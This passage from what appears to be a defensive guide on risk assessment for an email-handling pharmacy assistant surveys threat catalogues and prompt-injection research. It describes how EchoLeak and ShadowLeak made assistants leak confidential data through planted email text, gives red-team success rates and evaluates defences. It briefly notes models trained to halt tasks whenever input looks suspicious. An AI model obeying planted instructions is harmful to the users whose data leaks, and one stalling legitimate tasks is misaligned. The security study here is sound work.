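In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate list for models that take actions, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 contributors. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists its entries: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. The pharmacy needs this list too, since its assistant keeps notes and issues refunds.

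The entries overlap, so assessors shouldn't spend long deciding which one a misuse belongs to. Kumar and colleagues wrote a one-line test for each entry. Tool misuse, for example, means the agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its permissions, and exploitation of human trust means a person relies too much on wrong or deceptive output and then takes the harmful step. When they applied the tests to the 451 records within the list's scope, 350 fell under more than one entry.

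MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, grouped by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage) and technique (how they try to achieve it). According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), each technique now also has a maturity level, which separates techniques that have only worked in research from those with stronger evidence. A security team can use ATLAS to turn "someone injects text" into a sequence of steps to test. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, values ATLAS as a shared vocabulary and says that teams without one often overlook risks or treat them as a formality. But ATLAS only covers attacks, so it is little help with problems such as a patient misunderstanding a correct answer.

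NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the agency's general risk framework, is broader. It includes harms that can occur without an attacker, such as confident false statements and people's over-reliance on a system, and it suggests actions. It is probably the most useful of these catalogues for thinking about patients. But its entries are general, so the assessor has to work out what each one means for a refund tool.

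The 2026 LLM list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, the NIST profile and the agentic list, so nobody has to reconcile the catalogues by hand.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Earlier editions of the LLM list relied on the judgement of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) tested practitioners' votes against what it describes as thousands of real incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these incidents, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify.

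The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders wanted incident data to be able to change an entry's rank, but they didn't want one noisy year of data to override the practitioners' judgment. The vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents. It rose only from ninth to seventh. Prompt injection won the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone.

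The project can't have applied the weights to simple rank positions. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If both put it second, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first place. Presumably the project combined finer scores, such as shares of the vote, and prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin.

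The pharmacy also can't learn much about its own risks from a general ranking. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scores the severity of one risk, an attacker wasting the model's processing capacity, differently across scenarios. The attacker needs high privileges in one scenario and none in another.

### Why so few recorded incidents involve prompt injection

OWASP credits defenders for the small number of recorded prompt injection incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the OWASP document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The other possibility is that experts overrate the risk and few incidents are recorded because few attackers try it.

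One way to test these explanations is to look at serious attempts, which should be common if defences keep the count of successes low and rare if the risk is overrated. Web pages allow a partial test, because text planted on a public page is visible whether or not the attack succeeds. Google's researchers scanned archived copies of the public web and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But SecurityWeek reports that they saw no particularly sophisticated attacks, and that attackers did not yet seem to be using the published research at scale. The security firm Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, although the same templates on several sites suggested organised tools. This favours the sceptics, at least for web pages up to early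 2026, but it is weaker evidence about the pharmacy's inbox because nobody can scan other people's email.

Another weakness of OWASP's explanation is that it could account for almost any low count. Teams also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet the vote and the incidents agree on that risk. A defender of OWASP could answer that leaks are easier to count because the law often requires companies to report them. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, any successful defence must come mostly from the software around the model.

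Part of the gap may come from how people count. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 100 security advisories from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Prompt injection came third with 18, behind supply chain (44) and excessive agency (20). Misinformation had none. This is very different from OWASP's incident ranking, probably because advisories describe flaws in software, and when a model gives a wrong dose, there is usually no faulty line of code to report. OWASP's data included a database of AI harms, which presumably supplied most of its misinformation incidents.

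How incidents are labelled could also matter. Of the 18 advisories on prompt injection, 13 also involved excessive agency or improper output handling. A classifier that allowed only one label per incident might well label such a case by its consequence rather than as prompt injection.

The count can also be too low because successful injections go unnoticed, which is a much worse reason than good defence. A reply that sends a customer's order history to a stranger looks like any other in the outbox. Unless the customer finds out, the incident doesn't get past the first stage of the funnel.

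The low count is weak evidence for either side. Public records can't settle the question because they rarely mention defences that worked. In 390 of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected, the sources don't report how the controls performed. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends near-miss logs, which record failures that somebody caught before they took effect. The organisations running the systems are best placed to keep these logs, and the pharmacy could start one for its own inbox. Meanwhile, it should list both risks and give misinformation at least as much attention as injection, because the assistant regularly answers questions about medicines and can get one wrong without any attacker.

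### One pass through the pharmacy's workflow

The methods fit together in a single pass.

The assessor draws a diagram that shows the people and systems outside the workflow, the application and its model, the data stores (orders, leaflets, refund policy, memory) and everything that moves between them.

**One step is to mark every source of text that the pharmacy does not control.** These include customers' emails, attachments and forwarded messages, automatic notices from other companies, manufacturers' leaflets, delivery notes in the order database, and memories that the system drew from earlier emails. The last two are easy to miss because the pharmacy stores them itself.

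The assessment should list every action the workflow can take and the worst use of each. Replying to a patient counts as an action because the patient may act on the reply. Passing a message to the pharmacist also counts, and the danger there is delay.

**It helps to consider what each party might want or get wrong.** Their goals point to the misuse cases that Sindre and Opdahl mainly had in mind, while their possible mistakes point to the accidents that security methods tend to miss.

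| Action | Worst use | Who might want it | Who might cause it by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Someone learns which medicines a woman takes | A former partner posing as her | A relative who writes from a shared account |
| Change an address | Heart tablets go to an empty flat | A thief | A customer who forwards an old message with her previous address |
| Issue a refund | The pharmacy pays for a parcel that arrived | A fraudster | The courier company, through an automatic notice |
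| Answer a medicine question | A patient takes a dangerous dose | A customer looking for permission to take more | A parent who doesn't mention that the patient is a child |
| Save a note to memory | A false note distorts later replies | Someone preparing a later refund claim | A customer who describes her sister's allergy |
| Pass a message to the pharmacist | An urgent question waits for hours | A prankster who floods the queue | A patient who makes an emergency sound minor |

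Each cell in the last two columns can then become a sentence in the assessment that names the writer of the text, the point where it enters, the action that follows and the person harmed. "Prompt injection" alone is too vague because it leaves out what the assistant does and to whom.

This is the time to check for gaps using the catalogues and incident databases. Assessors who start with a catalogue may well see only what it contains, as happened with the three methods in the email workflow. At the pharmacy, the LLM list would add at least one misuse missing from the table, a flood of long emails that runs up the bill.

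### When the list is long enough

A minimum standard is at least one entry for every uncontrolled source and every action, or a written reason for having none. Beyond that, whether further searching is worthwhile depends on the chance that another step will expose a new misuse. Assessors can roughly estimate how many undiscovered misuses remain.

Suppose the pharmacist and a developer make their lists separately. She finds 20 misuses, he finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. He found half of hers, so if he also found half of all the misuses there are, the total is about 30:

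total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two lists together contain 25 misuses, which leaves about five to find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second.

The estimate assumes that the two people search independently and that every misuse is equally easy to find, and neither assumption is quite true. If both people have just read the OWASP list, they will find the same things, and the estimate will be too low. Kumar and colleagues reject this kind of inference for their own registry because their sources overlap and are not random samples. A high estimate is still a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is only weak evidence that the list is nearly complete.

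Another check is to compare the list with known problems. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) does this with applications deliberately built with flaws, whereas earlier studies mostly compared lists with expert opinion. The pharmacy could set last year's complaints aside before it starts, then count how many of them the finished list covers.

A list can also be too long. Six sources and six actions make 36 pairs. Adding the different parties can bring the total into the hundreds, and few people will read a form that long. It makes sense to merge two entries when the misuse they describe would harm the same people in the same way and call for the same measures.

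### Whether catalogues describe last year's systems

Any catalogue may be partly out of date by the time it appears. When OWASP released its agentic list, a project leader said that companies were already facing attacks on agents. The 2025 entry on misinformation dealt mostly with people who trust fluent text, and only the 2026 edition covers wrong answers that trigger actions in other software. According to *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary from the training company CyberDefenders, ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025 and about 101 in May 2026, so a copy from September would have lacked about a third of the techniques listed in May.

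The Alibaba Cloud case also fits the catalogues poorly. Kumar and colleagues' test for goal hijack requires instructions from an attacker, and that term doesn't describe well a cloud company that says it was looking for abusers.

But catalogues can also be updated fairly quickly. In February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without continuous human oversight, and mapped attacks on it to ATLAS. Old entries also stay useful. Shifat and colleagues found no new kinds of coding flaw in 295 advisories that mention LLM components. Most described familiar flaws, such as software that runs commands hidden in its input. In some, the attacker's text now reached the old flaw through a model.

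The objection is a good reason to start from the drawing, which the assessor can update whenever the workflow changes. If the pharmacy gives its assistant a tool for repeat prescriptions, the assessor can add a row and consider the tool's worst use before the tool goes live, even if no catalogue mentions that use. The assessment should also record which edition of each catalogue the assessor used, so that the next reviewer only has to check what has been added since.

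## Prompt injection

Prompt injection is direct when the user supplies the injected text, and indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads on someone's behalf, such as an email, a web page or the result of a tool call. For example, a customer injects text directly by writing a message that gets a pharmacy's assistant to ignore its refund limit. If a thief plants text in a fake delivery notice and a customer unknowingly forwards it, the injection is indirect, and the customer may lose a parcel.

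People may not be able to see the planted text. Microsoft (2025), describing how it defends its own products, notes that the text can be white on a white background and that a plain text file can carry it. Images, audio and video can also carry an injection if the model accepts them. The effect can also be delayed. In a hypothetical case from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. Weeks later, his assistant strongly recommends one cloud supplier, and the company commits millions to it. The assistant takes no forbidden action, and he has no reason to connect its slanted advice with the button.

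Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its developer's safety rules, for example to explain how to make a poison. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from indirect injection by who controls the input. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the request is harmful, so the model only has to refuse. In indirect injection, the request is legitimate, and the model has to ignore the planted text while still using the text around it. If an assistant refuses to process a suspicious email, it blocks the attack but leaves the customer who forwarded the email without an answer about her tablets.

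Direct injection falls between the two, and usage varies. In the Microsoft article *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, Ho calls every direct attack a jailbreak. This loses the useful distinction between breaking the rules of the organisation using the model and breaking those of its developer. A refund above the limit breaks the pharmacy's rule but probably none of the model developer's, so a model with excellent safety training might still pay it.

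### Why nobody has a complete fix

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that the resemblance between the two problems is misleading. Developers solved SQL injection years ago, which can lead people to expect a similar solution for prompt injection.

Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to databases. Early websites often took whatever a visitor typed into a form and pasted it into a command, so a visitor who typed a piece of SQL could read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries solved this by sending the command with blanks in it and supplying the visitor's words separately, so that the database never treats those words as a command.

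A language model receives instructions, emails and leaflets as one stream of tokens, with no separate place for data, and predicts the next token from everything so far. Role labels and training only make it more likely to follow some parts of the stream than others. David C describes the usual countermeasures (training, marking the data, detecting attacks) as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

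Models have no built-in division between French and English either, yet they rarely confuse the two, so the lack of a division doesn't by itself show that injection must keep working. Injection differs because the attacker chooses the text and can try one wording after another until the learned tendency fails. Hardly anybody spends weeks composing English that a model will take for French. A list of forbidden phrases won't stop an attacker, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

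Developers can make prompt injection attacks less likely to succeed but cannot show that success is impossible. David C writes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The argument may apply only to current models, since somebody might build one that takes instructions and data through separate channels. That would help, though perhaps less than it seems, because the data is supposed to influence what the assistant does. When a customer emails to say she has moved, the assistant should update her address. A model that never let emails affect its actions would be safe but useless, and a model that does let them must somehow distinguish the customer's email from a thief's.

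The other objection, which is more useful to an assessor, is that the argument is only about the model, and a workflow contains other software. If the address tool requires a code from the customer's phone, an email can't supply that code, however it is worded. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails even if the model goes wrong. Detecting injection deterministically is still an open problem, but developers can often block a particular consequence of it deterministically.

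The NCSC advises designers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", meaning a system with its own authority that an outsider can get to act on their behalf. Designers should assume that this will sometimes happen and limit the consequences. If the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that the job may not suit a language model. He also worries that prompt injection could follow the pattern of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because most websites had adopted the technology without the defence.

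### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, found that an outsider could use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, to extract a company's confidential data by sending one email to an employee. They reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public in June. Aim Labs named it EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

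*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that when an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history that the employee can open, and adds the relevant passages to the conversation. Because the mailbox includes mail from strangers, an outsider's text and the company's secrets could end up together in the model's input.

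The attack could leak anything in that input, including earlier exchanges with Copilot and the documents it had just retrieved. In the demonstration, the planted text made Copilot put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, it sent the data to a server that the researchers controlled. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click anything, though he did have to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email.

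Microsoft had several barriers. A classifier checked incoming material for injected text, but this email read like an ordinary message to a colleague. A filter removed external links from answers but didn't recognise every link format. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere. Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, but the email's instructions stopped it from doing so.

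All of these barriers were at the model's input or output. There was none in between to stop an outsider's text from directing what the model did with insiders' files. Ravia calls this failure an "LLM scope violation". *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends keeping external mail separate from internal documents and telling the model that external text carries no authority. It acknowledges that Copilot would then ignore some relevant information. For example, an employee who asks whether a supplier's latest offer matches the contract needs Copilot to use the supplier's email and the contract together.

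Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes embedded images and the kind of link used in the attack from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added ways to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes block the route by which data could leave and limit exposure to malicious messages, but they do not give the model a reliable way to distinguish instructions from other text in an email.

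There is no sign that anybody used the flaw for theft. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) records no exploitation. The entry lists two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US national database. Both scores are based on an attacker needing no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft scored the flaw higher because it judged that the damage crossed from one component into another and that the attacker could also alter some information.

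Ravia believes that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. His company sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, which is consistent with his claim. A firm that used Copilot in early 2025 could have listed this misuse in its impact assessment and still had no way to stop it. It could presumably have limited the loss by using Microsoft's sensitivity labels to keep its most confidential files away from Copilot.

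Within months, a similar flaw, *ShadowLeak*, turned up in OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research agent. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail and the web, a hidden passage in an email could make it look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an outsider's address. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own security software might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there was no evidence of victims.

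Both cases are researchers' demonstrations of what an attacker could do, and don't establish that attackers were doing it. The first attacks on Copilot came soon after its introduction, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to use against AI agents. That is evidence of intent more than of success, but an assessor can no longer treat injection as just a laboratory problem.

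### How often attacks succeed

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends on the attacks as well as the model, so a single rate means little without a description of how the test was designed.

The clearest demonstration, now dated, comes from January 2025, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test, which used AgentDojo, a public test bed from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, workplace chat and banking. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and, while doing it, comes across planted text containing instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions.

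The strongest attack that came with the test bed worked 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to organise a red team, a group that attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The team wrote new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, then tested them on the rest, where the strongest attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team had not used to write them.

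The model had not changed between the two measurements. A low figure from old attacks may only show that developers have seen those attacks.

Competitions pay people to invent new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the US and UK AI institutes. Excluding duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that participants hijacked every model at least once.

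The contest had 41 scenarios, but the published rates exclude four from a trial round. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing message contains text meant to make the assistant mark an important deadline as read. In the pharmacy, planted text could similarly keep a patient's urgent question from reaching the pharmacist.

An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and left no trace of it in its final reply. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users tend to read only the reply rather than a long log of tool calls.

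The paper calls its rates an upper bound on what an attacker could do in a single turn. Participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a stranger writing to the pharmacy would know much less. But the concealment rule lowers the rates, because it excludes attacks that did harm and left a visible trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those passed the concealment test. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of harmful actions works out at about 2%, roughly four times the headline figure. An impact assessment should use the rates of harmful actions, since heart tablets sent to the wrong flat do the same damage whether or not the assistant mentions it.

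More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was weak and could easily be due to chance. Attack success depended more on the developer, presumably because developers train their models differently. Attacks also succeeded more often against agents that called tools, as the pharmacy's does (4.8% of attempts), than against agents that wrote code (2.5%).

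The study also tested whether attacks transfer from one model to another. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against one of the weakest models worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A criminal can therefore develop an attack on a strong model that he rents himself, then try it on the pharmacy's assistant without having studied that assistant.

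Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic publishes injection results in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. The Decoder cites two results from the card for Claude Opus 5. Attacks on the model as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust to date on the outside benchmark for indirect injection.

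Zero failures in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of those a browser agent will meet, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They also can't be a random sample of what attackers will try next year, as the jump from 11% to 81% showed.

The setting in which a model is used can matter more than the model itself. VentureBeat reports that attackers made 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment in early 2026 and never succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. A supplier's assurance that its assistant runs on a robust model is therefore not enough, and the pharmacy should ask for tests of the assistant with its own tools and data.

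### What a 1% rate means over many attempts

An attacker who fails can send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack independently has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of *n* = 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing, so one persistent attacker is more likely than not to get past a workflow that stops 99% of attacks.

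The calculation assumes independence, meaning that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before. This is not quite true, because attackers learn from their failures, which raises the chance that later attempts succeed. But some targets resist nearly everything, and further attempts on them add very little to the overall chance of success. Published results can be used to check which effect is larger. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the other two rows come from VentureBeat and CAISI.

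| Model and test | One attempt | After repeated attempts | What independence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Same | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks on AgentDojo | 57% | 80% after 25 | almost 100% |

In every case, more attempts raise the attacker's chance of success, but by less than the formula predicts, probably because the average success rate covers workflows that differ in vulnerability. Suppose that half of all workflows resist every attempt and the other half fail on 2% of attempts. The average rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each workflow, attackers will have succeeded against about 43% of them, not the 63% that the formula predicts. The pharmacy doesn't know which half its workflow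 is in, and if it is in the weaker half, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 87%.

The contest shows the same pattern. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants made about 12,000 of them and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent and evenly spread, they would have succeeded in about 30. On the benchmark, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against the same model. The benchmark used attacks that The Decoder calls "very strong", whereas the contest counted every participant's failures, including beginners'.

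Before using the formula, an assessor has to find out what counts as one attempt in a reported rate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives a 1% success rate for attacks on Anthropic's browser extension and describes it as a meaningful risk. But the attacker in that test adapted and combined several known techniques, so one "attack" may already include many tries. The 2.0% rate for Opus 5 allows for 15 tries. If the tries were independent, that would correspond to about 0.13% per try.

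### When a red team keeps finding the same attack

Suppliers also often report how many successful attacks they found and trained against. In November 2026, He et al. examined whether training against more attacks gives better protection. They used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which each train a language model to write injections by rewarding it when one works. They ran both tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, then retrained it on each tool's successful attacks and tested the retrained models with three new kinds of attack.

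*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. Yet the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was more vulnerable. The worst of the new attacks hijacked it in 47.5% of tests, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

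He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, repeating it is the easiest way to earn a reward. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. A model that trains on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick but perhaps little else.

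The evidence is suggestive but thin. The two percentages represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, a gap that could be partly luck, although the same pattern in three of the four set-ups makes that less likely. The researchers had also chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The tests used only small models, and large developers may well collect more varied attacks. Still, a pharmacy that hears about "thousands of successful attacks" should ask how many different techniques they represent. It could also have a few people with different backgrounds try to attack its own assistant for a day, which may well find more varied attacks than another week of one automated tool.

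### Training and filters

Determined attackers have beaten many published defences, including some with a reported attack success rate of zero (Dziemian et al.). Controls are therefore best judged by how much they reduce the risk and what drawbacks they have.

Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection by showing it conversations that contain planted text and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. The differences between developers in the contest suggest that this training helps a lot, but it does not guarantee resistance. One of the 13 hijacked models was a version of SecAlign, which its makers had trained specifically to resist injection.

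The main drawback of training a model to resist prompt injection is excessive caution. If training gives a single score to a whole task, the model can learn to stop work whenever anything looks suspicious, which blocks the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built, tries to avoid this by scoring individual pieces of the model's output. It also rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 62% before. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the difficult cases. A pharmacy can't train a model, but it can choose one and ask its software supplier to report results after repeated attempts.

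An easier measure is to mark outside text so that the model can recognise it. Microsoft calls its version Spotlighting. The application puts random markers around the text, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes it, and tells the model not to obey any instructions in it. This makes attacks harder, but it still depends on the model's learned tendency to follow the application's instruction, and some versions make it harder for the model to do its task with the text.

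Input filters inspect text before the model reads it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages, and Microsoft also filters email for injected text before Copilot can use it. These filters catch crude and familiar attacks, which are probably most attacks. EchoLeak showed that filters can fail because an instruction to an assistant can look exactly like a polite request to a colleague.

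Because attacks are rare, filters can flag more genuine emails than malicious ones. Suppose the pharmacy gets 10,000 emails a month, of which 10 contain an injection. A filter that catches 9 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop about 109 emails. About 100 of them will be genuine, including some from patients with urgent questions. The pharmacy could have staff read the flagged emails, about five each working day, but it should not delete them automatically. David C advises being particularly suspicious of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

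### Designs that keep outside text from choosing actions

Training and filters are meant to keep the model from being fooled. Developers can also assume that it will be fooled, and arrange the software so that planted text can't determine which actions follow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published a set of design patterns for doing this in 2025. The patterns are easiest to understand by looking at what the pharmacy would have to change.

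The simplest design has the model read an email and pick one item from a fixed list, such as "address change" or "medicine question". Ordinary software does everything after that, so planted text can at worst make the model pick the wrong item. This design is less flexible, because a person has to handle any email that contains several requests or a request that isn't on the list.

In another design, the assistant sets its plan before it reads anything from outside. If an employee asks for a summary of today's complaints, the plan is to fetch the complaints and write a summary. Text in a complaint might distort the summary, but it can't trigger a refund, because refunds are not in the plan. The assistant also can't change the plan in response to what it reads, even if a complaint is urgent.

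A third possibility is to divide the work between two models. One reads outside text but has no tools. The other uses the tools and, in place of the text, sees only labelled slots such as "address from the email", which ordinary software fills in. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops this idea furthest.

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program for carrying it out, with the tool calls in order.
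2. Where the program needs something from an email or a document, a separate model without tools extracts it.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a written policy. The policy might say, for example, that a document may go only to people who already have access to it.

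The guarantee comes from the interpreter, not from either model. Even if planted text completely misleads the model that reads it, that model can only return a false value, and the policy still controls where the value can go. EchoLeak would have been difficult against such a design because the interpreter would have identified the data as confidential and the destination as an outsider's server.

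An agent using CaMeL completes fewer of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks than the same kind of agent without it, partly because some tasks can't be planned before the agent has read the data. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If they are too strict, the system keeps asking users for permission, and users who see many requests stop reading them. Microsoft's FIDES, which also tracks where data comes from, is likely to face the same trade-off between security and usefulness.

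Planning first and CaMeL both start from a request that the system can trust. An employee's question to Copilot usually qualifies, but the pharmacy receives requests by email from unidentified people. A stranger could ask for a change of address without injecting anything, and the assistant would plan the change as requested.

David C quotes a rule that fits this case better, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's level. While the assistant reads an email from an unidentified sender, it may do only what that sender is entitled to do, which at a pharmacy is to ask general questions. Once the customer has logged in, it can look up her order but nobody else's. This removes most of what an attacker could gain from an injection. It also adds a step for every customer,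 and some, like the father who doesn't use email, will need another way to prove who they are.

The rule causes a problem in mixed conversations. If a logged-in customer forwards a message from a courier, the assistant is processing text from both of them and should arguably drop to the lower level. Applied strictly, the rule would then stop the assistant from helping with the order the message is about. A workable compromise might let it look up her order but require her confirmation before it changes anything.

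### Limiting where data can go

Even after a successful injection, an attacker needs a way to get the stolen data out. Microsoft lists images that load automatically, links that a user clicks, and tools that can send or publish something. It also mentions covert channels, in which an observer learns a little from the fact that a tool was called. After a researcher reported the problem with images, Microsoft deterministically blocked that route and some related ones.

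Lists of approved destinations work well here if somebody checks what each destination can do. In EchoLeak, the approved address belonged to Microsoft, but the service behind it could forward a request to anyone. An assessor should treat any approved service that fetches or forwards content as a route for data to leave the system. If the pharmacy blocks all external links in replies, customers lose their parcel-tracking links, though it could keep these by having the order system insert them instead of the model.

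The pharmacy can't block the most obvious route for leaking data, because the assistant's job is to send replies to people outside. It can use ordinary software to check each reply before it is sent, for example by confirming that any order number in it belongs to the recipient. That would catch a copied order history but probably not a paraphrase, such as a mention that a neighbour takes antidepressants. Keeping other people's records out of the conversation is more reliable.

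Microsoft relies on human consent where neither detection nor blocking is good enough. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. If the pharmacy did the same, staff would have to read every reply, and patients who write overnight would wait until the shop opens. The pharmacy could instead require approval only for replies that contain personal data, and let the assistant answer general questions by itself.

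Monitoring makes it harder for an attacker to keep trying. As David C points out, an attacker will probably need to refine his text, and his failures leave traces, such as tool calls that the order system rejects. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and staff notice one sender's repeated refused refunds and block him after five attempts, his overall chance is about 5% instead of 63%. This works only if the pharmacy keeps the logs and somebody checks them. The logs will contain customers' emails about their medicines, so they need protection too.

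## Excessive permissions

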